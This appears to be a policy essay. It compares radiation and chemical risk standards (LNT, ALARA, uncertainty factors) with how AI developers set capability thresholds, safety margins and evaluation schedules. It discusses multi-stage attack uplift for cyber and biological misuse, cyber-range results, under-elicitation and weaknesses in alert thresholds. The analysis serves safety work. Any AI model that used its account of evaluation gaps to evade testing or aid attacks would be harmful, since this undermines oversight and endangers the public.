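Much of the evidence on higher radiation doses comes from the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Life Span Study has followed about 120,000 people from the two cities since 1950, including some who were away when the bombs fell. The group covers both sexes and all ages, with doses from almost nothing to several sieverts. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body whose advice shapes most countries' rules, concluded in 2007 that the risk of solid cancers rises in proportion to dose above about 100 mSv. Below that, chance and small biases increasingly hide any effect.

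Unlike the survivors, who received their doses in an instant, nuclear workers accumulate theirs over years, which might give cells time to repair the damage. INWORKS, an international study, linked the dose records of 308,297 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States to death registers. According to the review article *How Does Environmental and Occupational Exposure Contribute to Carcinogenesis*, the rate of death from solid cancers rose by 47 per cent per gray, with a 90 per cent interval from 18 to 79. (A gray measures absorbed energy, and for X-rays and gamma rays it equals a sievert.) Few workers received close to a gray. For someone who accumulated 20 milligrays (mGy) over a career, the estimate implies a solid-cancer death rate about 1 per cent higher than an unexposed colleague's.

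Smoking could also distort this result if workers with higher doses smoked more. If so, lung cancer deaths should have risen much faster with dose than deaths from other cancers. Lung cancer deaths rose by 56 per cent per gray, only slightly faster than deaths from solid cancers as a whole. This is some evidence against a distortion from smoking, but the interval for lung cancer is wide, from 8 to 102 per cent.

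A 2023 update of INWORKS in the *BMJ* estimated the increase for solid cancers at 52 per cent per gray. For doses below 100 mGy alone, the estimate was 112 per cent per gray, with an interval from 45 to 180. This estimate is imprecise, but it is evidence of harm in the range where the survivor data are no longer informative. Slow exposure doesn't seem to have protected the workers much. *Risk of cancer associated with low-dose radiation exposure* (Leuraud, Richardson and colleagues, 2021) compared them with survivors exposed at similar ages and found nearly the same increase in solid cancer deaths per gray.

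In *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure*, Haylock, Gillies and colleagues (2018) reported a lower figure for 167,003 workers in a British registry. Deaths from cancers other than leukaemia rose by 28 per cent per sievert, with an interval from 6 to 53. The study does not independently confirm INWORKS, which includes British workers from the same registry, but both studies found an increase that chance alone is unlikely to explain.

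### A straight line, a threshold or a benefit

One argument for LNT is based on how radiation hits cells. At very low doses, most cells receive no hit. Halving the dose halves the number of cells hit but doesn't make each hit weaker. Harm should therefore fall in proportion to dose, unless cells repair every hit perfectly or a single hit can never start a cancer. NRC staff judged in 2012 that a threshold was unlikely for this reason.

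The ICRP, the US National Academy of Sciences and the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP) all support the continued use of the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, according to The Hindu's *NRC backs Linear No-Threshold model for radiation safety*. The NCRP wrote in 2018 that nobody is likely to validate LNT at low doses, but recommended the model anyway because most studies of exposed people fit it and no alternative seemed more practical or prudent.

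The case for a threshold, or at least for much lower risk at low doses, relies on the cell's defences. Cells repair broken DNA, and badly damaged cells often destroy themselves. These defences may cope better when damage arrives slowly. In *Reevaluation of Radiation Protection Standards for Workers and the Public*, a 2025 Idaho National Laboratory report for the US Department of Energy, Wagner, Kanter and colleagues add that studies have generally found no statistically significant harm below 100 mSv at low dose rates. They also cite Kerala in India and Ramsar in Iran, where natural radiation is far above the regulatory limits but researchers have found no conclusive excess of cancer. The Health Physics Society, a professional body for radiation safety, likewise describes the observed effects below about 100 mSv as statistically indistinguishable from zero.

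But many of these studies may have been too small, and the INWORKS result below 100 mGy makes it harder to argue that there is no effect. The Idaho report also uses 100 mSv in two senses. The Health Physics Society's figure is a person's total dose above background, whereas Wagner and colleagues suggest considering 100 mSv as an annual limit for workers. A worker who received that much every year would reach 1,000 mSv in a decade, far outside the range the Society describes.

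Some scientists go further and argue for hormesis. In 2015 Carol Marcus, Mark Miller, Mohan Doss and others petitioned the NRC to drop LNT. Among other things, they wanted to raise the public limit a hundredfold to match a new workers' limit of 100 mSv, and to end the lower limits for children and pregnant women. *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis* describes studies that found less cancer in places with more natural radiation. But these places are often at high altitude, where the air is cleaner. Residents of Misasa, a Japanese spa area known for its radon, had unusually low cancer mortality in one study. A later study compared people within Misasa by the radon level in their homes and found no difference. The NRC rejected the petitions in 2021, noting that none of the leading scientific advisory bodies supports hormesis as a basis for regulation.

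The evidence favours some harm below 100 mSv over none, and gives little reason to expect a benefit. It can't show whether harm stays proportional to dose down to 1 mSv. According to a 2020 analysis cited by the NRC, any threshold for cancer would be no higher than 10 mSv, but no study so far could distinguish a threshold of 5 mSv from no threshold at all. Assuming that harm is proportional to dose isn't always the most cautious choice either, since some substances, such as lead, do more harm per unit at low doses.

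### Adding up very small doses

Regulators commonly assume that one sievert adds about 5 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer. That figure already includes a discount, because the ICRP halves the slope it derives from the survivors to allow for low doses and slow exposure. For 1 mSv, LNT gives

0.05 per Sv × 0.001 Sv = 0.00005

or 5 in 100,000. The NRC still relies on this kind of calculation. It wants to raise the dose that people may receive from a site's radioactive releases from 0.1 to 0.25 mSv a year. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reports the agency's estimate that this would raise the added risk of fatal cancer over 70 years from 0.04 to 0.09 per cent. Seventy years at 0.25 mSv comes to 17.5 mSv, which at 5 per cent per sievert gives 0.0875 per cent.

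Analysts can estimate harm to a whole population by multiplying the average dose by the number of people. If each of 330 million people receives 0.01 mSv, the total is 3,300 person-sieverts and LNT predicts 165 deaths, an added risk of one in 2 million per person. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation advises against this calculation for added doses at or below natural background levels.

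The 165 deaths come entirely from the assumption, since no study has measured an effect at 0.01 mSv. Assuming even a small threshold would reduce the number to zero. Nobody could check the prediction afterwards, because about 66 million of the same people will die of solid cancers anyway. The total also doesn't show how the risk is shared. If 3,300 people received one sievert each, the total dose and predicted deaths would be the same, but each person would have a 5 per cent risk and a much stronger claim to protection.

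These objections do not show that the harm is zero. If LNT is right, 165 is the correct expected number, and a regulator who dismissed every such dose as trivial could approve a hundred sources that together caused thousands of deaths. Person-sieverts are a poor basis for predicting how many people will die, but they are more useful for comparing two designs of the same plant, because any error in the slope affects both estimates.

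### Keeping the model and dropping the rule

LNT is a claim about how much cancer a dose causes, not how much anyone should spend to prevent it. Someone may accept LNT and think 5 in 100,000 too small a risk to regulate, or doubt it and still want people to avoid doses when doing so costs little. For about 50 years the NRC has combined the model with a rule known as ALARA, which requires licence-holders to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the limits.

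Doses are now far below those limits. At American light-water reactors in 2022, 58 per cent of monitored people received no measurable dose and nobody received more than 30 mSv. Wagner and colleagues see this as a sign that the rule has gone too far. If LNT is right, the rule has also prevented some cancers, and the question is whether preventing them was worth the cost.

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to reconsider both LNT and ALARA and to consider fixed limits instead. The order claimed that LNT and ALARA "lack sound scientific basis". The Idaho report followed in July 2025, and the NRC's proposal came a year later.

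| | Current NRC rules | Idaho report | NRC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption at low doses | LNT | LNT probably overstates the risk | LNT |
| Yearly limit for workers | 50 mSv | 50 mSv, with 100 mSv to be considered later | 50 mSv, or up to 100 mSv in one year if the five-year average stays below 50 |
| Yearly limit for the public | 1 mSv | 5 mSv | 1 mSv, with higher limits case by case |
| Duties below the limits | ALARA | No ALARA for workers | Set measures at set doses, such as training above 1 mSv and individual monitoring above 5 mSv |

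The NRC thus rejected the order's scientific criticism but accepted much of its complaint about the rule. It considered setting a fixed limit below which radiation would count as harmless, but found that the evidence did not support one for cancer. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) notes that keeping LNT is also easier to defend in court, because the agency reached the same conclusion in 2021 and little new evidence has appeared since to justify a reversal.

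The NRC opposes ALARA, arguing that companies and inspectors came to read it as "as low as possible". Its chairman, Ho Nieh, compares ALARA to telling drivers on a road with a 55-mile-an-hour limit to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. The American Nuclear Society, an association of nuclear professionals, also complains that people use ALARA to minimise doses without weighing the cost. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Texas Public Radio that ALARA was a fair idea, but that people disagree about what is reasonable.

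Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, responds that removing ALARA removes companies' incentive to keep up practices that protected workers and the public. His colleague Chanese Forté accuses the government of following the wishes of the president and industry instead of the evidence. Nicole Martinez, a Clemson University professor and member of the ICRP, supports the graded approach in principle, but she thinks workers should get personal dose monitors at 1 mSv a year, not 5, and objects to relaxing the annual limit without considering lifetime exposure. When it announced the proposal, the NRC (2026) described its dose limits as well below levels associated with known health effects. That is true of a single year's dose but not of a career at the yearly limit, because a worker would accumulate 100 mSv in two years.

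The NRC already has a way to make "reasonable" less vague. Zhang (2026), in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, reports that the proposal gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable cost. A rem is 10 mSv, so this is $520,000 per person-sievert. At a risk of 5 per cent per sievert, 20 person-sieverts cause one expected death, so the NRC would consider it reasonable to spend up to about $10.4 million to prevent one. Most companies' benchmarks are well above the NRC's figure, which supports the complaint about overspending. But the agency could have made such a price binding within ALARA. It rejected simply clarifying the principle because it doubted that this would end the dispute.

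The NRC expects the proposal to save industry and regulators together only about $10.5 million a year. At the dollar value the agency assigns to radiation dose, an extra 20 person-sieverts a year would cancel those savings, for example if 20,000 workers each received 1 mSv more. Amir Bahadori, a professor at Kansas State University who considers the proposal broadly consistent with the science, told Nuclear News that workers might also demand higher pay if their doses rose. The NRC expects existing plants to change little and hopes mainly to speed up the design of new reactors, so the benefits could be larger than its estimate.

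The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA, according to McDermott's Associated Press article *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026). Public comments on the NRC's proposal closed on 31 August 2026, and the rule could take effect early in 2027. In November 2026, the NRC published a rule on contested licensing hearings under the same executive order (National Law Review, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026), but it doesn't appear to have published a final radiation rule by early December.

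AI developers can separate the assumption from the rule in the same way. A company could assume that every improvement in its models adds some risk, and still reserve its most expensive safeguards for models above a threshold. An equivalent of ALARA would require the company to reduce risk as far as reasonable at every level of capability. This would be harder to apply to AI than to radiation, because nobody can calculate how much risk a filter removes the way engineers calculate the dose a lead shield blocks. Specific safeguards at fixed levels of capability, like the NRC's steps at 1 and 5 mSv, would be easier for a company to follow and for an outsider to check.

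### Attacks with several stages

The cellular argument for LNT depends on a single hit being able to cause harm, but in a complicated attack the attacker must get through every stage. The attacker's chance of success in the expected-harm formula is therefore the product of the chances of passing each stage after passing the ones before it. Suppose there are three stages, two fairly easy and one hard.

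| | Easy stage | Easy stage | Hard stage | Whole attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| A model perfects the easy stages | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A better model also helps with the hard stage | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The first model raises the attacker's chance of success from 0.25 to 1 per cent, and the second raises it to 10 per cent. Until a model helps with the hard stage, improvements to the other stages cannot raise the chance above 1 per cent. The curve therefore starts almost flat and then rises steeply, although it has no true threshold.

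The same shape appears even when no stage is especially hard. An attacker with a 50 per cent chance at each of ten stages succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. If the chance at each stage rises to 70 per cent, the overall chance is about 3 per cent, and at 90 per cent it is 35 per cent.

Results on the UK AI Security Institute's cyber range fit this pattern. Models that averaged between 2 and 16 of the attack's 32 steps never completed it, while Claude Mythos Preview, which averaged 22, completed it in three of ten runs in its first evaluation. There were too few runs to trace the curve precisely, but the average number of steps did little to predict how suddenly full completions would appear.

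Active Site's laboratory trial is also compatible with a bottleneck, since the people with AI were ahead at 21 of 22 steps but no more of them finished than people without it. Chance could also explain this pattern. Small gains can still matter a great deal when an attack has many stages. If a model made each of 22 successive steps just 3 per cent more likely to succeed, it would nearly double the attacker's overall chance of success, but a trial the size of Active Site's could not detect the effect on any single step.

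### Why a flat start may not be safe

The flat part of the curve is flat only when measured in percentage points. In the example above, the model that helps with just the easy stages makes success four times as likely, which is enough to exceed a trigger set at a doubling. If five groups make one attempt each per year, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from about 1.2 to 4.9 per cent. The invented company described at the start would accept a rise of only 0.1 percentage points, so this model would cause a rise about 37 times the company's limit, even though it doesn't help with the hard stage.

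Attackers may also find a way around the hard stage. They could hire someone to do it, or choose a different method that avoids it. Suppose another route has the same two easy stages and a third stage with a 5 per cent chance of success. Once a model makes success at the easy stages certain, the attacker's chance on that route is 5 per cent, five times the apparent ceiling of 1 per cent. A developer that tests only the most familiar route would miss this. Repeated attempts also improve an attacker's chances. Someone with a 1 per cent chance of passing the hard stage on each try has a 63 per cent chance of passing it at least once in 100 independent tries.

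The hard stage also differs from person to person. A specialist might have a 90 per cent chance at the stage that defeats most novices, but only a 10 per cent chance at each of the other two, for an overall chance of 0.9 per cent. A model that guarantees success at those two stages raises the overall chance to 90 per cent. Among millions of users, individual curves will steepen at different levels of model capability, so total harm can climb gradually from an early point even though each person's curve starts flat. Toxicologists have a similar reason to doubt that whole populations have thresholds, because some people are much more sensitive to a chemical than others.

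Expected harm also depends on the number of attempts. Raising the chance of success from 0.25 to 1 per cent adds 0.075 expected successes a year if there are ten attempts a year, and 75 if there are 10,000. Online fraud involves many attempts and few stages, so harm could grow roughly in proportion to the help that models give. Biological attacks involve more stages and far fewer attempts, so it is more plausible that harm barely rises when models give only a little help.

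### Extrapolating up instead of down

Radiation scientists measure harm at high doses and extrapolate downwards. If the true curve is flatter at low doses than a straight line, the linear no-threshold (LNT) model overstates the harm, and people pay for more protection than they need. AI developers assessing biological weapons risk have to extrapolate upwards, from a few measurements of models that gave little detectable help to stronger models. If the true curve bends upwards, a straight line through those measurements will understate the danger.

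In the three-stage example, the chance of success rises from 0.25 to 1 per cent, and then to 10 per cent with the next model. A developer that had seen only the first rise and assumed a straight line would expect the next model to reach 1.75 per cent. Assuming a straight line is therefore cautious for models weaker than those already found to be dangerous, but it can greatly underestimate the risk from models stronger than those found to be harmless.

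For fraud and simple cyberattacks, the best working assumption is that every increase in useful help adds some harm, since nothing about how these crimes work suggests a long initial range where more help adds little harm. For biological weapons, a developer could reasonably assume little added harm below its threshold if it can identify the stage that holds attackers back and show that its model doesn't help them pass or avoid it. Current tests don't make this possible for the whole series of steps in an attack. Anterola and colleagues found no indicator for delivery, and no published laboratory trial has measured how much 2026 models help novices. Until such evidence exists, a developer should allow for some added risk from models below the threshold, and should not use their apparent harmlessness to predict how dangerous the next model will be.

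## Setting the size of the safety margin

A developer that doesn't know exactly where serious harm begins can require stronger safeguards at a capability level some way below the one it believes to be dangerous. The distance between the two levels is the safety margin. Toxicologists have set margins for chemicals since the 1950s, usually by dividing a dose from an animal study by at least 100. AI developers have tried something similar, but they lack the measurements to show that their margins are large enough.

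### From an animal study to a limit

A toxicologist starts by choosing a point of departure, the dose from which to calculate a limit. Traditionally this is the highest dose at which researchers saw no harmful effect. If even the lowest dose tested did harm, the toxicologist uses that dose instead.

This method rewards companies for running small studies, which are more likely to miss harm and so lead to a lenient limit. Suppose a dose harms one animal in ten. A group of ten animals will show no harm at that dose about 35 per cent of the time, and a group of 50 less than 1 per cent of the time.

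Many toxicologists now prefer a benchmark dose, the dose at which a curve fitted to all the results predicts a fixed increase in harm. They use the lower end of the confidence interval for that dose. A small study gives a wide interval and usually a stricter limit, so companies have a reason to run larger studies.

The toxicologist then divides the point of departure by an uncertainty factor for each important thing that the study leaves unknown.

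| What is unknown | Usual factor |
|---|---|
| Whether people are more sensitive than the animals | 10 |
| How much more sensitive some people are than others | 10 |
| Which dose is harmless, if even the lowest one did harm | up to 10 |
| What lifelong exposure does, if the study was short | up to 10 |
| Whether there are effects that nobody has studied, such as harm to offspring | up to 10 |

If 10 mg per kilogram of body weight per day did no harm in a good lifelong study, the limit is

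10 ÷ 10 ÷ 10 = 0.1 mg/kg per day

or 7 mg a day for someone who weighs 70 kg. If 10 mg/kg was instead the lowest dose that did harm, another factor of 10 cuts the limit to 0.01 mg/kg. A short study could cut it to 0.001, and missing data to 0.0001. The final limit would then be 100,000 times lower than the dose in the study and would mostly reflect what nobody knew. Reviewers at the US Environmental Protection Agency recommended in 2002 that the combined factor should not exceed 3,000, and that the agency should avoid setting a limit at all if four or more of these gaps each needed a full factor of 10.

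The point of departure can affect the limit more than the factors do. European authorities that started from different effects have set very different limits for bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics.

### Where the hundredfold rule came from

Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed the hundredfold margin in 1954. They argued that people might be more sensitive than laboratory animals and that some people are more sensitive than others, but the number itself was a judgement. The factors of 10 and 50 in the limits on radio waves are also judgements.

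Later evidence gives the number some support. Small animals generally clear chemicals from their bodies faster for their size than people do. By a common rule, the dose per kilogram that has a given effect is inversely proportional to the fourth root of body weight. A 70 kg person should be about four times as sensitive as a 250 g rat, since (70 ÷ 0.25)^¼ is about 4.1, and about seven times as sensitive as a mouse. Much of the first factor of 10 therefore corrects for a difference that toxicologists expect. In a rat study, only a factor of about 2.4 remains to cover unexpected differences between rats and people.

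Safety factors of 10 are sometimes too small. Thalidomide caused birth defects in people at doses far below those that harmed rats. For some chemicals, newborns and people whose enzymes work slowly can differ from the average adult by more than a second factor of 10 would cover.

A hundredfold margin can also be too large. The American upper limit for vitamin A is 3 mg a day, only about three times the recommended intake for men. Applying a factor of 100 would put the limit below the amount people need. Regulators accept a narrow margin here because vitamin A has benefits and they have data from humans. AI models have benefits too, so a developer can't assume a wider margin is always better.

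### Substances without a safe dose

Some chemicals cause cancer by damaging DNA, and regulators generally assume that no dose of them is completely safe. For these, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has since 2005 used the margin of exposure:

margin of exposure = reference dose ÷ people's actual intake

The reference dose is usually the lower end of the estimated range for the dose that causes tumours in an extra 10 per cent of animals. EFSA considers a margin of 10,000 or more of low concern. It reaches that figure by multiplying the usual factor of 100 by 10 for differences in how well people repair DNA, and by another 10 because the reference dose is itself harmful. If harm were proportional to dose, a margin of 10,000 would mean an added cancer risk of about one in 100,000 in the test animals.

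The margin for acrylamide, which forms when people fry or bake starchy food, is well below this. EFSA's reference dose is 0.17 mg/kg per day, so an adult who takes in 0.0004 mg/kg per day has a margin of 425.

The margin helps regulators decide which substances to deal with first, something they couldn't do under the older European advice to keep every such exposure as low as reasonably achievable. The margin doesn't predict how many people will get cancer. EFSA also doesn't have to choose a curve for low doses, a choice that can change the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude.

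An AI company could likewise publish the distance between its current model and the weakest model known to have given dangerous help, without claiming that everything in between was harmless. To do so, it would need a unit for measuring that distance.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) measured its margin in effective compute, roughly the computing power needed to train an equally good model without recent improvements in method. Anthropic committed to testing for dangerous abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months in case better fine-tuning or tools had increased a model's abilities. It aimed to design tests that a model would trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which it became dangerous.

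Most of this buffer covers the gap between tests. A model that just misses the trigger can grow fourfold before the next test, which leaves a factor of only 1.5 for errors and the time testing takes. In version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic uses a ninefold rise in effective compute as an example of a year's ordinary progress. At that rate, effective compute grows by a factor of 1.5 in a little over two months.

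Anthropic built further caution into the scoring. To test whether a model could survive and gather resources on its own, it planned to set tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. A model would pass a task by succeeding once in ten tries, and would trigger the threshold by passing half the tasks. Anthropic reasoned that someone could easily improve a model that succeeds a tenth of the time. But a model with that success rate on a task would still fail all ten tries about 35 per cent of the time, just as a test on ten animals can miss a harm that affects one in ten.

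Anthropic couldn't show that the buffer was sixfold. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes, it acknowledged that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer (Anthropic, 2026). It couldn't confidently predict buffers with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly as models grew.

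Anthropic had also finished one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between scheduled tests from three months to six so that staff wouldn't have to rush. That should reduce under-elicitation, the failure to bring out a model's full abilities. But it doubles the time in which better tools and fine-tuning can add to those abilities, so the safety margin needs to be larger.

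Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, required evidence that a model was "sufficiently" far below each threshold. Staff had to forecast informally how much results might improve before the next round of testing. They also had to allow for the possibility that someone would steal or fine-tune the model in the following months, although the company conceded that such effects were very difficult to estimate. If a model was only just below a threshold, the company could allow less than the usual fourfold growth before the safeguards were ready. These are sensible things for a margin to cover, but an outsider can't check whether a model is "sufficiently" far below a threshold.

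### Alert thresholds and the European Code

Google DeepMind (2024) originally aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It promised an "adequate" safety buffer but did not say how large it would be. If the buffer had been the same size as Anthropic's, growth between two tests would have used up all of it.

Google DeepMind now sets alert thresholds below its capability thresholds, to warn it when a model might reach one before the next full assessment. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company does a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model, and repeats it for a later version if a material gain in capability could undermine the case that the risks are acceptable. It may test more often or move the alert thresholds if progress is too fast for the existing buffer.

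When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the dangerous level and draws up a response. If the company judges that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the response may include changing the alert threshold. This allows the company to correct a bad test, but the company could also raise the threshold each time a model reached it.

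In April 2026 Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels to its framework, to cover significant risks that arise below its main thresholds. These levels call for proportionate safeguards and apply to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to AI research and misalignment. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, supports the new levels but criticises the framework for still relying on the company's own judgement, with little external accountability.

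The European Code of Practice requires a safety margin but doesn't specify its size. Under the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the margin must allow for changes in the source of the risk, such as gains in capability after the assessment. It must also allow for error in the assessment, taking into account under-elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments, and for safeguards that fail or that attackers evade. Developers who sign the Code have to explain their margins in a report to the EU's AI Office, so at least one outside body can question those margins.

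The only proposal here that resembles the toxicologists' hundredfold rule applies to risk rather than capability. *Responsible Scaling*, a report from the AI policy think tank IAPS, tentatively suggests that companies set one safety threshold 100 times lower than the next. If the higher threshold were a one in 10,000 chance of disaster per year before safeguards, the lower one would be one in a million. Dividing a probability by 100 makes sense mathematically, but a developer would have to estimate probabilities that small, and no current test can do that.

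### Warning levels for biological weapons

The higher biological thresholds describe the end of a long process in which someone makes and uses a weapon, so it is easier to conclude that a model is below the threshold than that it has crossed it. Showing that a model has crossed it requires evidence about the whole process, which a developer can't ethically test from start to finish. The developer can argue that the model is below the threshold just by pointing to one stage where the evidence is missing.

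A developer could correct this imbalance by adding warning levels below the existing thresholds and tying each to a stage that holds attackers back. Each level would be based on something a trial can measure, such as how long novices take to finish a harmless version of the stage or how often an expert has to correct the model's advice. When a model reached a level, the developer would have to apply specific safeguards or justify withholding them.

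These measures also need smaller trials. Active Site would have needed roughly 320 people in each arm to detect a doubling of its 6.6 per cent success rate. By the same statistical standards, about 63 per arm would be enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation in the number of steps people complete. But completing more steps may not lead to more finished weapons, so a warning level based on such measures can more easily justify stronger tests or moderate safeguards than withholding a model.

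### Why dividing by ten doesn't work for AI

A toxicologist can divide a dose by ten because a tenth of a milligram means the same thing in any study, but a tenth of a test score depends on how the score is expressed. Suppose a developer believes that a model becomes dangerous when it scores 99 per cent on some test. Dividing that score by ten gives a threshold of 9.9 per cent. But the developer could equally express the score as the odds of a correct answer, which are 99 to one. Dividing those odds by ten gives 9.9 to one, or a threshold of about 91 per cent. Nothing about the model shows which threshold is right.

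Effective compute avoids this problem, because a developer can meaningfully halve or double it. But each doubling may not add the same amount of dangerous ability. Claude Opus 4.6 never completed the full attack on the UK AI Security Institute's cyber range, but two months later Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of its first ten runs. A buffer that assumes smooth progress could fail during a jump like that.

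The factors of ten that toxicologists use also have some evidence behind them, since researchers have compared the effects of many chemicals across species and between people. Nobody has a comparable record of how much tests of AI models underestimate what attackers later achieve with them, and AI models, unlike chemicals, keep getting more capable.

### A margin measured in time

A developer can use that growth to size the margin. One suitable measure is task length, the time a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks that a model completes half the time. An eight-hour task takes twice as long as a four-hour one, so ratios have a meaning. If task length doubles every D months, then over t months it grows by a factor of

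2^(t ÷ D)

If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months and tests are six months apart, task length grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, between tests. A model line that scores just below the trigger at one test could therefore handle tasks nearly three times as long by the next.

If the developer then needs time to build safeguards while its models keep improving, the margin has to cover that period as well. The table assumes that building them takes four months.

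| Doubling time | Six months between tests | Six months between tests, plus four to build safeguards | One month between tests, plus four to build safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.0 | 10.1 | 3.2 |
| 4 months | 2.8 | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| 7 months | 1.8 | 2.7 | 1.6 |

A developer that expects to keep training after the trigger fires, perhaps because its competitors will, needs a margin large enough to cover the growth in capabilities while it builds the required security measures. Anthropic promised in its 2023 policy to pause training if the security measures for the next level weren't ready, so its margin didn't have to cover months of further growth.

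Testing every model before release also reduces the exposure, but staff may use a new model, or thieves may steal it, before it is tested. Users also find ways to get more out of a model after its release. A developer that publishes the weights can't add safeguards later, so it has to allow for these improvements over the model's whole useful life.

### Working out the size

Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer believes its models become dangerous when they can complete tasks of 80 hours, and that task length doubles every four months. It could size its margin in five steps:

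1. Measure the test's error by repeating it. If the true task length could plausibly be 1.5 times the result, that error is worth about 2.3 months of progress, since task length takes that long to grow by half.

2. Estimate under-elicitation by comparing earlier test results with the best that outsiders later achieved with the same models. If outsiders managed tasks 1.5 times as long, add another 2.3 months.

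3. Add the longest gap between tests, here six months.

4. Add the time needed to build and check the safeguards, here four months, unless the developer will pause.

5. Convert the total back into task length. The total is 14.7 months, or a factor of about 12.7, so the trigger should be at 80 ÷ 12.7, or 6.3 hours.

The developer can shrink this margin without taking more risk. Monthly testing would raise the trigger from 6.3 to about 15 hours. If the developer also prepared the safeguards in advance, the trigger could rise to about 30 hours. Paying for better tests and early preparation therefore lets the developer offer more capable models under ordinary safeguards.

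The accuracy of this calculation depends on the 80-hour figure. If experts' estimates of the dangerous level range from 40 to 160 hours, a cautious developer would use 40, which halves the trigger to 3.1 hours. Task length may also be a poor measure of some dangers. Most of the tasks that researchers can time and score automatically involve software, so progress on them may be weak evidence of a model's ability to help with laboratory work. Where progress has been uneven, the developer should use the largest rise it has seen over a comparable gap instead of average growth.

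It should then check the margin against experience, as the European Code suggests by mentioning the accuracy of past assessments. If one model in a series is well below the trigger and the next is already past the dangerous level, the margin was too small.

### The policy choice inside the factors

Critics object that using uncertainty factors makes a decision about how much risk to accept look like a technical calculation. This effect is largest when regulators multiply several cautious factors. Suppose the correct value for each of four unknowns is typically 3 and exceeds 10 only one time in 20. Using 10 each time gives a combined factor of 10,000. If the four are independent and follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a multiplicative scale), a combined factor of 900 would be large enough 95 per cent of the time, and 10,000 would be large enough about 99.95 per cent of the time.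 A regulator may want that much protection, but it should choose it openly rather than arrive at it by multiplying cautious factors.

Small reductions also compound. If a company cuts each of four factors by a fifth, the total margin falls by 59 per cent, even though each cut looks minor on its own.

The objection is a good reason to publish the best estimate, each allowance and the intended chance of failure separately. Readers can then dispute the growth rate without disputing the company's tolerance for risk. The European Code lets the company set its own tolerance, but a published margin would at least let others see how cautious the company had chosen to be.

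### Alarms that come too early

A wide margin can also reduce safety. In the example above, the trigger could fire more than a year before any model was dangerous. Users would put up with extra filters, nothing bad would happen, and the company's staff might conclude that the trigger meant little. They would then be more likely to dismiss it when a model really was dangerous.

The best remedy is to make the early response cheap. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for simple multiple-choice tests first, with thorough tests only if a model did well. Similarly, crossing an alert threshold can trigger a larger trial or work on safeguards, which would still take effect only at the capability threshold. If a follow-up trial costs $2 million, about what Active Site spent, it is worth running if more than one alarm in 500 prevents $1 billion in harm.

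Developers will still need to move some alert thresholds, because some tests will prove too sensitive. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic could replace a test that fired too early, but only after confirming that the model wasn't close to being dangerous and updating the public policy before it resumed training. A similar rule would suit any alert threshold. The developer should have to show, with a harder test, that the model lacks the dangerous ability. The absence of harm after earlier alarms shouldn't be enough, since an alarm with a wide margin is supposed to sound long before any harm occurs.

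## Deciding when the evidence does not settle the question

A safety margin determines where a developer sets its trigger, but experts may still disagree after a test about whether a model is dangerous. Whether to add the stronger safeguards then often depends on who has the burden of proof. When the evidence is weak, the developer adds them if it must first rule out the danger, but not if the people who want them must first show that the model is dangerous.

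### Who has to prove what

Suppose a regulator tests 100 models, of which ten are dangerous and 90 harmless. Its test has a 5 per cent chance of flagging a harmless model and a 36 per cent chance of flagging a dangerous one, which was the power of Active Site's laboratory trial to detect a doubling of novices' odds of success. If the regulator instead uses a test of the same size to rule danger out, it will clear about 36 per cent of the harmless models and wrongly clear about 5 per cent of the dangerous ones. The table gives average results for this weak test and for a strong one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

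| Test and rule | Dangerous models left without safeguards, out of 10 | Harmless models given safeguards, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak test, act when harm is shown | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| Weak test, act unless harm is ruled out | 0.5 | 57.6 |
| Strong test, act when harm is shown | 1 | 4.5 |
| Strong test, act unless harm is ruled out | 0.5 | 9 |

The two rules give similar results with the strong test, but with the weak test the regulator either misses most of the dangerous models or burdens most of the harmless ones, depending on the rule. The burden of proof therefore matters most when the evidence is poor, as it is for biological weapons.

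The burden of proof also affects how much evidence developers collect. If a developer may go ahead until someone shows harm, it has little reason to pay for a trial that could only count against it. Requiring the developer to rule out harm gives it a reason to pay for a large trial, because a small one will rarely clear its model. But the developer then also has a reason to choose a test that is easy to pass, so someone else should check whether the test could have detected the danger.

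No trial can rule out every effect, however small, so a rule that requires a developer to exclude harm has to state how much harm. Otherwise, the developer can never satisfy it.

### The break-even probability

The simplest way to choose between the two errors is to compare their costs. Safeguards are worth adding when

p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

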